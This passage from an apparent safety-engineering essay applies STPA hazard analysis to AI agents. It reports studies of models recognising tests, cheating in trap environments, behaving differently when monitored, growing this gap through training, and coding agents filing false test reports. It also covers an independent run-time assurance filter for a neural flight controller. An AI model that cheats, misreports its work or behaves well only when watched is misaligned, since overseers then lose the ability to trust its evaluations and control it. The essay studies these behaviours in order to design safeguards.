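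Leveson and Thomas tell analysts looking for the causes of a UCA to consider the controller's beliefs about other controllers and about the future. These could include an agent's belief that it is in a test. If an agent deletes real records because it wrongly believes it is in a simulation where deletion has no consequences, the cause is a flawed process model, and clearer information might prevent the deletion.

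The scenario is different when an agent misbehaves because it correctly believes that nobody is monitoring it. Its process model is accurate, so the flaw must be in the control algorithm. Better feedback would make this agent more dangerous, because it would be wrong less often about whether it was being monitored.

One of the Handbook's causes is a control algorithm that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". "Changes" can include retraining, though "degradation" suggests a controller that is getting worse at its job. A retrained agent may become less safe even as it performs better by its developers' measures.

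STPA also has a security extension, STPA-Sec, which considers deliberate attackers. (*SafeT-Next Generation Safety Assessment Framework for Railway* studied it as a way to include threats from information technology in railway analyses.) The Handbook makes a smaller concession to security, asking analysts whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw in the control algorithm. This treats the adversary as someone outside the controller who tampers with it, which describes a person who poisons an agent's training data quite well. It is a poorer description of an agent that adapts without outside interference, for several reasons:

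- The company can try to keep an intruder out, but it has deliberately given the agent access, and the agent's commands carry valid credentials.
- An intruder has to discover the safeguards, whereas an agent may encounter them in every task and, through training, in thousands of earlier ones.
- An intruder intends to evade the safeguards. An agent may evade them without any such intention, because training reinforced behaviour that happened to get past the checks.
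- A company can't retrain an intruder. It can retrain its agent, which is an advantage if the training works and a further source of risk if it doesn't.

An insider is a closer analogy. Treating the agent as part of the staff's worst-case environment is a sound way to derive constraints, because it covers a malicious agent, a careless one and everything in between. But this approach is so conservative that if the agent can write to production, almost nothing the staff do counts as safe, so they first have to limit what the agent can access.

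The adversary model is also little help in choosing a remedy, because it covers everything the agent might do without distinguishing an agent that misread an instruction from one that learned in training to hide its mistakes. An analyst would therefore benefit from using it to set limits on access, and then analysing the agent as a controller with its own process model and goals.

### A neural network behind an independent filter

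An earlier analysis of a learned controller avoided most of these difficulties. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted one. The wingman would stand in for an uncrewed aircraft but carry a human safety pilot who could take control at any time. The network would learn by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). A filter called run-time assurance can alter any command from the network before the aircraft executes it.

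If x is the state of the aircraft and u_des is the command the network wants to give, the filter sends

u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

In words, it sends the command closest to the network's choice that satisfies every barrier constraint BCᵢ. Each constraint comes from a quantity h that has to stay at or above zero, such as the distance between the aircraft beyond the required minimum. The filter lets h shrink quickly when it is large and slowly when it is close to zero:

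ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As a simplified example, suppose the wingman could set its closing speed directly and α(h) = 0.5h per second. With 40 metres to spare, it may close at up to 20 metres per second; with 4 metres to spare, the limit is 2. If the network commands 30 metres per second with 40 metres to spare, the filter reduces it to 20. A real aircraft can't change speed instantly, so the safe set must also exclude states in which the aircraft is already closing too fast to avoid a collision. The set W in the safety game excludes such states for the same reason.

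The constraints do not include the network's policy, so a network that had learned to fly as close to the lead aircraft as it could would trigger the filter more often but would not get past it. The guarantee depends on the filter having accurate information about both aircraft's positions and how the wingman responds to commands, and on the network being unable to alter the filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as completely independent of the main controller. Besides the safety pilot, their plan includes a separate system that switches off the experimental controller if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions.

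The analysis covered only flights planned for daytime, in good weather and away from other traffic. It was done before the system was developed, so it isn't evidence of how the filter performs in the air. Hobbs and colleagues define UCAs to include unsafe feedback as well as unsafe commands, so the coding agent's false test report would itself be a UCA by their definition.

A company with a coding agent can copy this filter's independence from the controller more easily than its mathematics. An allowlist gate outside the agent's control does a similar job for commands. Engineers can measure the distance between two aircraft, but no comparable quantity falls to zero when code becomes harmful, so they usually have to rely on tests and reviews, which an agent's output can influence.

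### Adaptation within a task

A model can adapt within a task or through retraining. Within a task, its policy stays the same but responds to cues, so the model behaves differently when a session looks like a test. Retraining changes the policy. Engineers can look for adaptation within a task by giving the same model different cues, but they have to compare versions of the model to find changes from retraining.

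Models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues tested only whether models can tell the difference when asked, and they regard the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

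The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two of Anthropic's models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Telling the models in the prompt that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap, so its good behaviour in obvious traps may be weak evidence of how it behaves in the rest of its work.

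*SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some needing a single reply and others requiring them to control a simulated robot. Where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of the single-reply episodes and 6% of the robot episodes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes when it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites similar work in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities.

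Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered most. Attempts that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

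An analyst's column for "monitored or not" may therefore be too coarse to predict an agent's behaviour. That behaviour may depend on what the agent thinks the test measures. This belief is part of its process model, so it belongs in the loss scenarios. The value at stake may matter too. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models were told to follow a rule at the expense of a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by 5 to 50 percentage points on average. About a quarter of the variation depended on the particular pairing of model and value.

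Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer, so readers can't tell which way to correct the results.

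Cheating also complicates measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol changed depending on how METR scored cheating. A company that uses such estimates to choose its safeguards could choose the wrong ones.

### Adaptation through retraining

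A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting only cases in which the model stated its awareness. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model was more aware.

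Training can also widen the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a model built for the experiment, the gap in compliance with company rules grew from 1–18% to 43–95% during reinforcement learning. A control model mostly showed no such effect.

Training scored only the monitored rows of the context table. A policy that always complies and one that complies only when monitored earn the same reward there, so the reward does not favor the first. The control model's results suggest that this equal reward alone is usually not enough to produce the gap. The model's existing tendencies matter too, and they are harder for an analyst to examine than the reward.

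Retraining doesn't change the marks in the table, since merging unchecked code into production is as hazardous for the new model as for the old one. But engineers need to re-examine the loss scenarios and any variable that depends on a check, because the new model may have learned to pass the check without doing what the check was meant to verify. They may also need new tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae adds that this can happen even in simulations built from real conversations, if the simulated responses from software tools are inconsistent.

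Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of mismatch, between safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy, as a hazard. They derive a constraint requiring the system to detect the mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle. Detecting it will be difficult if the evidence comes from tests the model recognises. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable. A company in that position can't show that its safeguards match the model, so under the constraint it would be prudent to restrict what the model can do.
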